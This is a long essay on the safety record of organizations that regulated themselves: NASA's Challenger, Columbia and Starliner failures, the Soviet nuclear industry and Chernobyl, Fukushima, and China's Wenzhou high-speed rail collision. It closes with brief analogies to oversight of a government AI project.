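NASA owned the space shuttle, flew it and decided for itself when it was safe to fly. It lost two of its five shuttles and fourteen astronauts in 135 flights. The Navy's reactor program supervised itself in much the same way but reports no reactor accidents. Secrecy explains little of NASA's record, because the agency worked mostly in the open. After both accidents, investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the managers whose work they checked, though it is less clear how much that dependence contributed to the accidents.

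### The O-ring seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and shipped them in segments that workers joined at the launch site. In each joint, two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick kept the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty protected the rings from the heat.

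When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first O-ring had to seal the widening gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup, but the same bending could unseat it, so from 1982 NASA classed the joint as having no backup. Cold added to the danger by making the rubber stiff and slow to spring back.

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea, so engineers could inspect the seals after each flight. Only one of the first nine flights had O-ring damage in these joints. From the tenth flight, in 1984, inspectors often found that hot gas had eaten into a ring or leaked past it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), led by William Rogers, found that NASA's own leak test was a likely cause of the damage. Workers tested the joints by pumping in gas. Marshall had doubled the test pressure, which sometimes blew holes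 in the putty and gave the burning gas a path to the rings. In 1985 managers told Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

### The launch-eve teleconference

NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986. It had already postponed *Challenger*'s launch several times when, on January 27, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing for the next morning. That evening Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight, when gas had leaked badly.

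Marshall's managers had some reasonable objections. Nobody had set a minimum temperature for the O-rings, and gas had also leaked past one on a launch at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's executives talked privately for half an hour, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching, against its engineers' advice.

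The engineers had a stronger case than their charts showed, because the charts left out the flights with no damage. By the Rogers Commission's count, all four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 1/300.

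This slightly overstates the case, because the commission chose its cutoff after the accident, but anyone on the call could have done the calculation.

Marshall's managers did not mention the argument to the senior officials who gave final approval. The next morning, hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

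### The silent safety program

After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference.

At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch, so an inspector who held up a launch was delaying their own supervisor's work. At headquarters, only two of the chief engineer's 20 staff worked on shuttle safety, and their combined time on it was about a third of one full-time job. Marshall's safety staff also shrank as flights became more frequent. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after its first four flights, and apparently expected routine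 flights to need less checking.

Some of the safety staff's failures had no obvious link to their bosses' interests. In 1983 Martin Raines, the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, submitted a change that ended the reporting of flight safety problems to the shuttle managers there. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. Marshall's safety office had all the O-ring records but never checked them for a trend. Its director, Wiley Bunn, admitted that with the records in the right order, "the data just jumps off the page at you." Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup.

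### Why the weakness came back

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint with a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a headquarters safety office that reported to the head of the agency. The new joint worked, but the office had much less effect because it could not direct the safety staff at the centers, who still relied largely on the shuttle program for their funding. In 1990 GAO recommended paying the safety staff from a central budget. Thirteen years later, the investigators of the second accident found that the program still largely paid for its own safety checks.

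The shuttle flew 87 missions in a row without losing a crew, and each success made spending on safety staff a little harder to defend. Graham Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal on the second investigation, noted that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. After the 1986 accident, people at NASA remembered why it needed strong safety staff, but the agency had not protected the staff's funding for when that concern faded.

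### The foam strike on *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles an hour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the foam breached the heat shield on the wing's front edge. During the return to Earth on February 1, superheated air entered the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure. *Columbia* broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and its crew of seven died.

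The shuttle's original specifications did not allow any debris to hit it. But foam had been coming off the external tank for two decades, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying before its engineers had finished studying why.

Launch films reviewed the next day showed the strike on *Columbia*, but not how badly it had damaged the wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and the board counted three separate requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the effort after failing to find anyone with a "mandatory" need for the pictures. The engineers could hardly prove such a need without first seeing the damage. They instead used a computer program that its designers had tested on much smaller debris,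 and concluded that the crew was not in danger. This time safety staff attended the meetings, but they did not press for the pictures.

Ham believed that nobody could do much about a damaged wing anyway. NASA later found, in an analysis for the board, that it might have rescued the crew with another shuttle, *Atlantis*, if it had learned of the damage early enough. The rescue would have been rushed and dangerous, but the managers never got as far as considering it.

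They were also under pressure to keep to a schedule. NASA had promised to launch a key part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. During *Columbia*'s flight, Ham wrote that the earlier justification for flying despite the foam losses had been "lousy." She worried that the weak justification might delay the next mission, whose launch preparations she was due to manage.

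### Conflict of interest or normalization of deviance

On one reading, both accidents came from a conflict of interest, because the people who decided whether to fly were also responsible for flying on time. The best evidence is that Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers after the teleconference, in the commission's words, "to accommodate a major customer." Ham's two jobs during *Columbia*'s flight also fit this reading.

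The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for years and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that Marshall's managers had mostly followed the rules. When engineers first saw O-ring damage, they calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, so they approved the next flight. They then treated similar damage as normal and slightly worse damage as only slightly unusual. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to knowingly trade safety for schedule, because the engineers believed at each step that the joint was safe enough. Thiokol's engineers had supported earlier flights with this joint, which helps explain why their sudden alarm did not persuade Marshall.

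*Power to Explore*, an official history of the Marshall center, similarly complains that most later writers simply repeated the commission's case against the center's managers. Unlike Marshall, Vaughan had no stake in that argument.

The two accounts differ on whether separating safety staff from management would have helped. If managers' interests silenced the warnings, safety staff with their own budget and bosses would have spoken up. If Vaughan is right, independent staff might have agreed with everyone else on the teleconference, because they would have learned what counted as normal from the same engineers. They would have helped only if they had done their own analysis and held to the original standard. The same would apply to safety testers in a government AI project if they learned from its developers which alarming results to ignore.

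Raines and Bunn fit Vaughan's account better, because no manager had to silence them. Understaffing partly excuses Bunn's office, and it has more to do with NASA's priorities than with the office itself. In the model of divided effort, an agency rewarded for launches will put less effort into work that nobody sees.

The accounts also overlap. Vaughan thought that budgets and deadlines had shaped what engineers accepted as normal, which would explain why NASA's standards kept drifting toward launching rather than delay. Production pressure can bias an organization's judgment for years without anyone deciding to take a risk.

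### The independent technical authority

The Columbia board, which Vaughan advised, gave NASA's organization as much weight as the foam as a cause of the accident. It called for an independent technical authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that the shuttle program "should not be deciding its own margins." According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers from the standards. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

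This remedy makes sense on either reading of the accidents. The separate budget addresses the conflict of interest. The power over waivers and anomalies addresses normalization, because program managers who want to accept a defect have to persuade someone who is not used to it. This benefit may fade as the authority's engineers get used to the defect too.

NASA gave engineers and safety officers separate funding and a formal line of authority outside the programs, though they still answered to the head of the agency. It also created a center for independent testing and analysis, which was still assessing high-risk projects in 2025, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*.

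The clearest test of the new arrangement came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed the next launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue, and that a delay would put more pressure on later flights. The two officials accepted that the risk was mainly to the shuttle and did not appeal. The flight went well. Unlike in 1986, the person in charge heard the objections and the public could read about them, but the official responsible for getting the shuttle flying again still made the final decision.

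The shuttle made 22 more flights after *Columbia* and retired in 2011 without another loss. This does not show that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was (111/113)^22, or about two in three.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two NASA astronauts flew to the space station in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built and operated under contract. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. NASA brought Starliner back empty in September and returned the astronauts on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

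In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight and classed it as a "Type A mishap," its most serious category. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, describes the three root causes the investigators identified. NASA had been too hands-off to understand the capsule it was buying, Boeing had let the thrusters operate outside their tested limits, and NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. NASA had a conflict of interest even though it did not own Starliner, because it needed the program to succeed.

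Some people at NASA felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand in 1986, and *Columbia*'s engineers in 2003. By 2024 NASA had had separate technical authorities for about twenty years, yet the burden of proof had still shifted to the people with safety concerns. This suggests testing a safety system by what happens when nobody is sure, whatever its organization chart looks like.

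NASA eventually made the cautious choice and returned Starliner without its crew. Another thruster failed on the way back, and one more failure in the same direction of control would have killed anyone aboard. The policy of having two providers had encouraged NASA to take risks with Starliner, but it also made this choice easier, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, commended NASA's handling of the Starliner flight in early 2025, according to Tribou, in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. A year later the panel criticized the agency for not declaring a mishap while the capsule was in orbit, which had left people unsure who was in charge of the decision. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth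 orbit* also reports the panel's warning about staff losses, which would shrink NASA to about 15,000 people by the end of 2026, its smallest workforce since 1960. The panel's principles for technical authority, listed in Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), include adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure, both of which the Columbia board had asked for in 2003.

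Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, has been unusually frank about Starliner, though the decisions he criticized were his predecessors'. He also turned Artemis III, which the panel had judged unsafe as a Moon landing, into a practice flight in Earth orbit. His hardest decision will probably be about Artemis IV, the landing planned for 2028. In October 2026 the panel, which can advise NASA but cannot stop a launch, said it would recommend that the agency re-examine the mission (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*). NASA requires only one uncrewed landing test, and the lander does not have to show that it can return to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts on the Moon before China lands its own and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

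## The Soviet nuclear industry and Chernobyl

After both of NASA's shuttle accidents, outside investigators questioned the managers and published their findings. The Soviet nuclear industry faced no comparable scrutiny. The state owned every reactor, and no private competitor, free press or independent court could expose its mistakes. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine.

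### Two ministries and an inspectorate

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made Soviet nuclear weapons, was responsible for designing the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow was the reactor's scientific manager. The Ministry of Energy built and ran the Chernobyl plant.

Semenov's *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983) describes three inspectorates that supervised safety, covering engineering, nuclear safety and public health. But the nuclear safety inspectorate was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building until 1984, according to a Soviet commission's 1991 report reprinted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The ministry that designed the Chernobyl reactor had therefore also judged its nuclear safety.

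Soviet rules required designers to list every way a new plant broke the safety standards, so that the inspectorate could decide what to allow. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed nothing, although the commission later found violations of nine articles of the nuclear safety rules. All three inspectorates approved the plant's safety report in 1975.

In 1983 the government created a state committee for nuclear safety out of the ministry's inspectorate, but its powers stayed narrow. In July 1986 investigators told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the committee supervised only the nuclear parts of a plant. An inspectorate of the Ministry of Energy, which ran the plants, checked the generators. These details come from *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the National Security Archive's translation of the top-secret notes. At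 the same meeting, Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov wanted inspectors to have an absolute right of access because "now they are not allowed anywhere," according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), taken by an aide to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

### How the reactor exploded

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms, and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

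How dangerous this is depends on a number called β, the fraction of neutrons that appear after a delay. In a reactor like this one it is about half a percent. While the chain reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going, power changes slowly enough to control. If something strengthens the reaction by more than β, it can grow without them. At 2β, each generation of neutrons is about 0.5 percent larger than the one before. With roughly a thousand generations a second, power would grow in one second by a factor of

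1.005^1000 ≈ 150

if nothing interfered. The RBMK's designers had calculated that losing all the cooling water would add at most 2β and then shut the reactor down. Later calculations, the first of them in 1980, gave 5β and no shutdown.

Operators controlled the reactor with neutron-absorbing rods that took 18 seconds to insert fully. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which also absorbs neutrons, so power briefly rose at the bottom of the core.

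The accident happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until the diesel generators started if the plant lost its outside electricity. They should have settled this before the reactor, Unit 4, opened in December 1983.

1. At 2 p.m. on April 25, with the reactor at half power, the operators disconnected its emergency cooling for the test. Kiev's grid controller then asked them to wait, and they kept the reactor at half power for nine more hours.
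2. At 12:28 a.m. power fell almost to zero, for reasons that remain unclear. Xenon, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators pulled out most of the rods but reached only 200 megawatts of heat, instead of the planned 700 or more. Soon the equivalent of only eight rods remained in the core, and the rules required at least 15.
3. At 1:23:04 they began the test anyway. The turbine slowed, along with the pumps it was powering, and more water turned to steam.
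4. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nobody has established why. The rods started down, and within three seconds alarms showed power rising dangerously fast.
5. Seconds later fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and destroyed the building.

The IAEA's experts thought the rods had probably turned a dangerous situation into a disaster, but they could not be certain. A pump failure or a broken pipe could have caused much the same accident.

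Two workers died on the night of the accident and another 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The association represents the nuclear industry, but for later effects it relies on the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The committee attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers and 15 deaths to the accident and sees no evidence of any other major effect on public health.

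Other estimates include cancers too few to show up in the statistics. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, working with the World Health Organization's cancer agency, projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated 93,000. Much of the difference comes from how many lightly exposed people each estimate includes, and from the disputed assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at low doses.

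### What the designers knew

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But by May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute was telling a ministry commission that the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system, which it did not get until after Chernobyl.

In May 1983 a KGB officer reported that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country, and someone underlined the passage (Samoylov, 1983). That year Semenov, a deputy head of the IAEA who had worked at the first Soviet nuclear power plant, wrote for the agency's readers that a serious loss of coolant in an RBMK reactor was "practically impossible."

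At the end of 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 discovered that the control rods could add power as they entered the core. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods. In February 1984 the chief designer told the plants that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody put the limit into the operating rules. The Soviet commission thought the limit would have been too loose anyway.

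The plants received a letter, but their operators did not learn that the emergency shutdown could fail. In their instructions, the 15-rod minimum was a way to keep power even across the core. The equipment that calculated the number was 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

The designers may not have grasped the danger. They had never calculated how bad the effect could get, and the IAEA reports a widespread belief that the conditions for it would never arise. Secrecy also contributed. Vladimir Dolgikh, a senior party official, complained to the Politburo about the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, and Chernobyl's staff never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

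Ignorance only partly excuses Soviet officials. When a Politburo member asked Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable, he replied: "Yes but you will not find it in the papers." He said the Academy of Sciences and its president had resisted change. Money probably mattered too, because the reactor's tendency to speed up as water boiled came partly from efforts to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Within a month and a half of the accident, officials had announced extra absorbers and a rule that most control rods must stay at least 1.2 meters inside the core. The investigators told the Politburo that the safety measures would make the reactors less economical.

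### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

In August 1986 Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the main cause of the Chernobyl accident was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the operators. The agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, found this plausible, and its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) put most of the blame on the operators.

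In early May V. P. Volkov, a safety researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, had already written to the Soviet leadership with a different explanation, blaming the control rods and the effect of steam. In June a government council largely set aside calculations that supported his explanation. The council's chairman, Anatoly Aleksandrov, ran the Kurchatov Institute and so shared responsibility for the reactor. In July the investigators told the Politburo that the operators' mistakes were the key cause, but they also described both design flaws.

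Chernyaev records the energy minister asking whether the government should now "present lies to the IAEA." Gorbachev answered that it should keep nothing secret unless it was specifically military. Yet the delegation to Vienna seven weeks later did not mention the flaw in the rods, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it abroad in 1987. A Soviet court convicted six Chernobyl employees of criminal negligence. They had blamed the reactor's design in their defense, according to the publisher's description of *Producing Power* (Schmid 2015).

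INSAG revised its account in 1992, in the report known as INSAG-7:

| What the operators did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Broke a rule | No such rule existed |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | Broke a rule | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not cause the accident |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Would have saved the reactor | Normal at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
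| Left too few rods in the core | Broke a rule | Broke a rule, with worse effects than anyone had told them |

INSAG-7 called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged," above all their decision to change the test on the spot. But it gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a regulatory system that could not resist pressure for production. The rules did not require the plant to get the inspectorate's approval for the test.

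INSAG relied heavily on the 1991 Soviet commission, which the inspectorate's successor had appointed. That agency had a reason to blame the designers, though the commission criticized the inspectorate as well. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, argued in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG's revised account still contained errors about the cooling water.

### State ownership, secrecy and dictatorship

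Gorbachev blamed the Chernobyl accident on "the monopoly in science and in industry." The evidence partly supports him. The ministry that wanted more RBMKs had designed them and supervised their nuclear safety, and no competitor offered the Ministry of Energy a different reactor. In 1968 the two ministries chose a gas-cooled design for Chernobyl, but a year later they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. Their own planning documents rated it the worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds. The commission also thought that rewards and penalties encouraged operating staff to put planned output ahead of safety.

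State ownership did not have to work this way. Academician Valery Legasov told the Politburo that the owner of a Soviet-built plant in Finland had replaced its automation with Swedish and American equipment. That owner, Imatran Voima, was a state company, but it operated in a democracy and answered to a separate safety authority. The comparison is imperfect because the Finns had bought a different, safer type of Soviet reactor.

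The dictatorship was the main reason the known flaw in the RBMK's control rods did not become public. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, published an article questioning where the country was building its nuclear plants. According to Gorbachev, officials then humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign journalists. Even after the accident, the Communist Party kept its files from elected legislators until 1991, as one of those legislators recalls in *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* (Yaroshinskaya, 2011). In the United States, the AEC had also kept quiet about its failed cooling tests, but a newspaper reported them within months. No Soviet newspaper could have reported the control rod flaw, which was discovered more than two years before the explosion.

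A democratic government that ran an AI project would still have a press and courts, but it could easily reproduce the Soviet secrecy between ministries. The reactor's designers kept its operators from understanding it, although both worked for the same state. If an AI project classified its test results, the agencies using its models might not learn how those models had failed in testing.

Separating the inspectorate from the ministry in 1983 and 1984 was a sensible reform, but the new committee never went back to examine the reactor, as its representative admitted to the Politburo. After the accident the government dismissed the committee's head. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Pick New Head of Nuclear Power Committee* reported that his replacement had run a nuclear plant since 1973. The new head must have understood reactors well, but he came from the industry he was supposed to regulate.

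### Fukushima's private owner

Private ownership does not guarantee safety either. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), then a private utility, owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and the result of "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO." The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between the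 regulator and TEPCO as "regulatory capture."

Japan's free press and independent courts did not prevent the Fukushima accident, but they probably helped the country learn from it faster. The parliamentary inquiry published its findings 16 months after the accident, while the Soviet commission that examined the RBMK's design in detail finished its report almost five years after Chernobyl.

In July 2012 the Japanese government took majority control of TEPCO because the company could not pay for the Fukushima disaster by itself. In September, about two months after this increase in state ownership, Japan made nuclear regulation more independent by opening a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

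## China's Ministry of Railways and the Wenzhou collision

China broke up its Ministry of Railways in March 2013, less than two years after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The ministry had planned, built, run and regulated the national railways. The reform gave safety regulation to a separate agency but kept the trains in state ownership, so it helps show what a separate regulator can add when the state is still the owner.

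### A ministry that regulated itself

*Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) describes the Ministry of Railways as having its own police force, courts and judges, and nearly as many employees as the US government's civilian workforce. The State Council (2007), China's cabinet, had put the ministry in charge of both supervising railway safety and investigating accidents. The ministry also bought signals from a state company, China Railway Signal and Communication (CRSC), and decided whether they were safe to install.

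Liu Zhijun became minister in 2003 and took charge of a plan for 7,500 miles of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world had. According to Xiao's *Conceiving Chinese Speed* (2024), fast trains had been a symbol of modernity in China since Deng Xiaoping rode a Japanese bullet train in 1978. Officials promoted "Chinese Speed" at home and abroad. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) compares the bullet trains' former status with that of the manned space program.

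In April 2008, a collision on an ordinary line in Shandong province killed 72 people, and some newspapers blamed the ministry's campaigns to make trains run faster. That autumn the government more than doubled spending on high-speed rail to fight the global recession. When Zhao Jian, a professor in Beijing, publicly objected to the pace of construction, Liu summoned him and advised him to keep quiet. The ministry cut a year from the schedule of the Beijing–Shanghai line so it could open in June 2011, in time for the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary.

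There was also a respectable reason for the haste. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) points out that China's railways could not meet basic demand. People who could not get a train might travel by road instead, and a World Bank specialist told Osnos that Chinese roads killed as many people every five or six hours as high-speed trains had killed in four years. A regulator that delayed the new lines could therefore also have caused deaths. The NRC's critics make a similar argument about nuclear power.

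### How the trains collided

To detect trains, railway engineers divide a line into sections and run a weak electric current through the rails of each one. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, which shows that the section is occupied. If the equipment fails, it should show a red signal in case a train is there, but the LKD2-T1, the control equipment at Wenzhou South station, could fail and show green.

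On the evening of July 23, 2011, a storm passed over the line:

1. At about 7:30 p.m. lightning blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1. It then showed one section of track as clear whether or not a train was there.
2. Staff noticed other faulty signals nearby. Zhang Hua, a dispatcher in Shanghai, told the driver of train D3115 that if he met a red light, he should proceed by sight at less than 12 miles an hour.
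3. The faulty signaling automatically stopped D3115 inside the section that looked empty. The driver could not restart the train for more than seven minutes. He called the dispatcher six times but could not get through.
4. At 8:24 Zhang cleared the next train, D301, to follow on the same track. He did not warn its driver about the signal fault.
5. At 8:29 D3115 moved into a section with working detection and reappeared on the screens. Dispatchers tried to warn D301, but it hit D3115 less than a minute later at about 62 miles an hour.

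Several cars fell from a viaduct. The official toll was 40 dead and 172 injured.

Zhang had lost track of a train, but his equipment and working conditions made this easy. Li, Tang and colleagues found in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* that he was working a 12-hour shift and handled eight other trains between sending out D3115 and D301. He believed the signaling would fail safely. The rules also let both him and the operator at Wenzhou South control trains in the faulty section, so D3115 had two controllers, and neither could reach it.

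The simplest precaution was to stop all trains until the signals worked. Wang Mengshu, a deputy head of the official investigation, told Osnos that the maintenance staff "didn't dare" do this. The Beijing–Shanghai line had suffered embarrassing delays in its first weeks, and a ministry manager said high-speed staff had heard that more delays would affect their bonuses. The pressure for punctuality reached the people who could have stopped the trains, but this only suggests that it influenced them, since they may also have misjudged the danger.

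### The buried wreckage

The railway reopened the line within about a day. In that time, workers dug a pit beside the viaduct and pushed the front of a train and other wreckage into it. An unnamed railway employee told Xinhua (2011), the state news agency, that workers had to clear space for heavy machinery and that the railway had also buried wreckage after the 2008 collision. But he said that in 2008 investigators had finished collecting evidence before the burial.

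The official investigators later accepted the railway's explanation. They concluded that the burial had stopped before any vital evidence was covered, according to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011). Even so, the organization most likely to be at fault had controlled the evidence on the first day and had a strong interest in getting trains running again.

The Party's propaganda department told editors, "Do not question, do not elaborate." But unlike Soviet citizens in 1986, people in China had social media, and passengers had posted from the trains. Many people were furious that officials had called off the search before rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive. A state television host departed from his script to ask whether the country could have roads that did not collapse. Workers dug the train up again. Within a week officials had also raised the compensation for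 each death from 500,000 yuan, which some families had provisionally accepted, to 915,000.

### What the investigators found

The State Council appointed an investigation team the day after the crash. The team published its report on December 28, 2011, more than a month after the legal deadline. It blamed serious design flaws in the equipment, weak safety management and a poor response to the lightning damage.

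Its findings on how the LKD2-T1 won approval are the most relevant to self-regulation. A CRSC research institute developed the equipment in six months, beginning in June 2007. Han (2012) reports that the institute set up no formal development team and did not test the system comprehensively. CRSC failed to supervise the institute, and the ministry allowed the equipment to be installed at Wenzhou South without enough testing. The equipment had passed inspection in 2008, gone into use across the country and won first prize in an industry competition for new technology. The ministry needed signals for lines it was in a hurry to open, and no outside body had to agree that the signals were safe.

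The report held 54 people responsible. Beijing Review (2011) names the three the State Council mainly blamed: Liu, the ministry's deputy chief engineer Zhang Shuguang, and CRSC's former chairman Ma Cheng. Blaming Liu was fair, because he had run the ministry when it approved the equipment. But he and Zhang were also convenient people to blame, since the Party had removed Liu for corruption in February 2011, five months before the crash, and Zhang was already under investigation. Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* describes internet users who thought the government was still evading responsibility.

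A more serious weakness was that the investigators, according to Railway Gazette, did not tell passengers whether other lines had similar faults, although they did discuss whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults they found.

### The 2013 reform

In an MIT thesis, Dong (2012) analyzed the collision and recommended a professional train safety authority "at the highest level." The government created a weaker body, the National Railway Administration, under the Ministry of Transport to handle technical standards and safety supervision. The ministry itself took over railway planning and policy, and a new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains and tracks.

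Safety was only one reason for the reform, as it had been when Congress split the AEC. According to China Daily's *China to dismantle Railways Ministry* (2013), the official aims were to reduce bureaucracy and make service more efficient. The ministry was also deep in debt, and Yang and Cao reported doubts about whether it could repay.

The new regulator initially ranked below the company it regulated. A chart in slides from UNCRD (2018), a United Nations development center, shows the company with the rank of a ministry and the regulator one level down, inside the transport ministry. In the Chinese government, an agency normally cannot give orders to one that ranks above it.

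Senior officials also moved between the organizations. Sheng Guangzu, the last railway minister, became the first head of the company. Lu Dongfu, the regulator's first director, replaced him in 2016. Yicai Global's *China Railway Is Said to Have Hired Rail Administration Head* later reported that another head of the regulator, Yang Yudong, was joining Lu as general manager. A regulator who hopes to run the company next has a reason not to antagonize its managers, although a former regulator may well take safety more seriously than a career railway builder would.

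The reform separated the regulator from the railway operator but left the regulator with some responsibility for promoting railways. *Presentation of NRA (China)* (2014), from the international railway association UIC, lists research on development plans among the regulator's duties. In October 2026 the regulator issued a five-year technology plan that calls for demonstration projects in areas such as trains running at 250 miles an hour, and for research on magnetic levitation trains that would go 50 percent faster, according to Xinhua's *China unveils railway sci-tech innovation plan for 2026-2030* (2026).

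### Traffic and accidents since 2013

China's railways carried 1.67 billion passengers in 2010 and 2.81 billion in 2016. In the first ten months of 2026 they carried a record 4.13 billion, on an average of 11,670 passenger trains a day, according to People's Daily Online's *China's railway network handles record 4.13 billion passenger trips* (2026).

No train accident since the reform has killed as many people as the Wenzhou collision. In March 2020 a train in Hunan province hit a landslide and derailed, killing one person and injuring more than 100. In June 2022 a high-speed train hit a mudslide in Guizhou province, killing the driver. The deadliest accidents have mostly involved track workers. A passenger train killed nine of them in Gansu province in June 2021, and an inspection train killed 11 at a station in Kunming in November 2025.

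The Kunming accident is the best evidence that the new regulator does useful work. Investigators found that the site supervisor had sent the crew onto the track before the dispatch order arrived, and that the station's liaison officer had not properly warned the crew about the train. The regulator published these findings seven months later and held the state operator's Kunming subsidiary responsible, as Xinhua's *Probe finds safety violations behind fatal railway accident in SW China* (2026) reports. The investigators also cited "inadequate industry supervision," which may have been a criticism of the regulator's own staff. Under the old ministry, the organization that ran the train would also have controlled the investigation.

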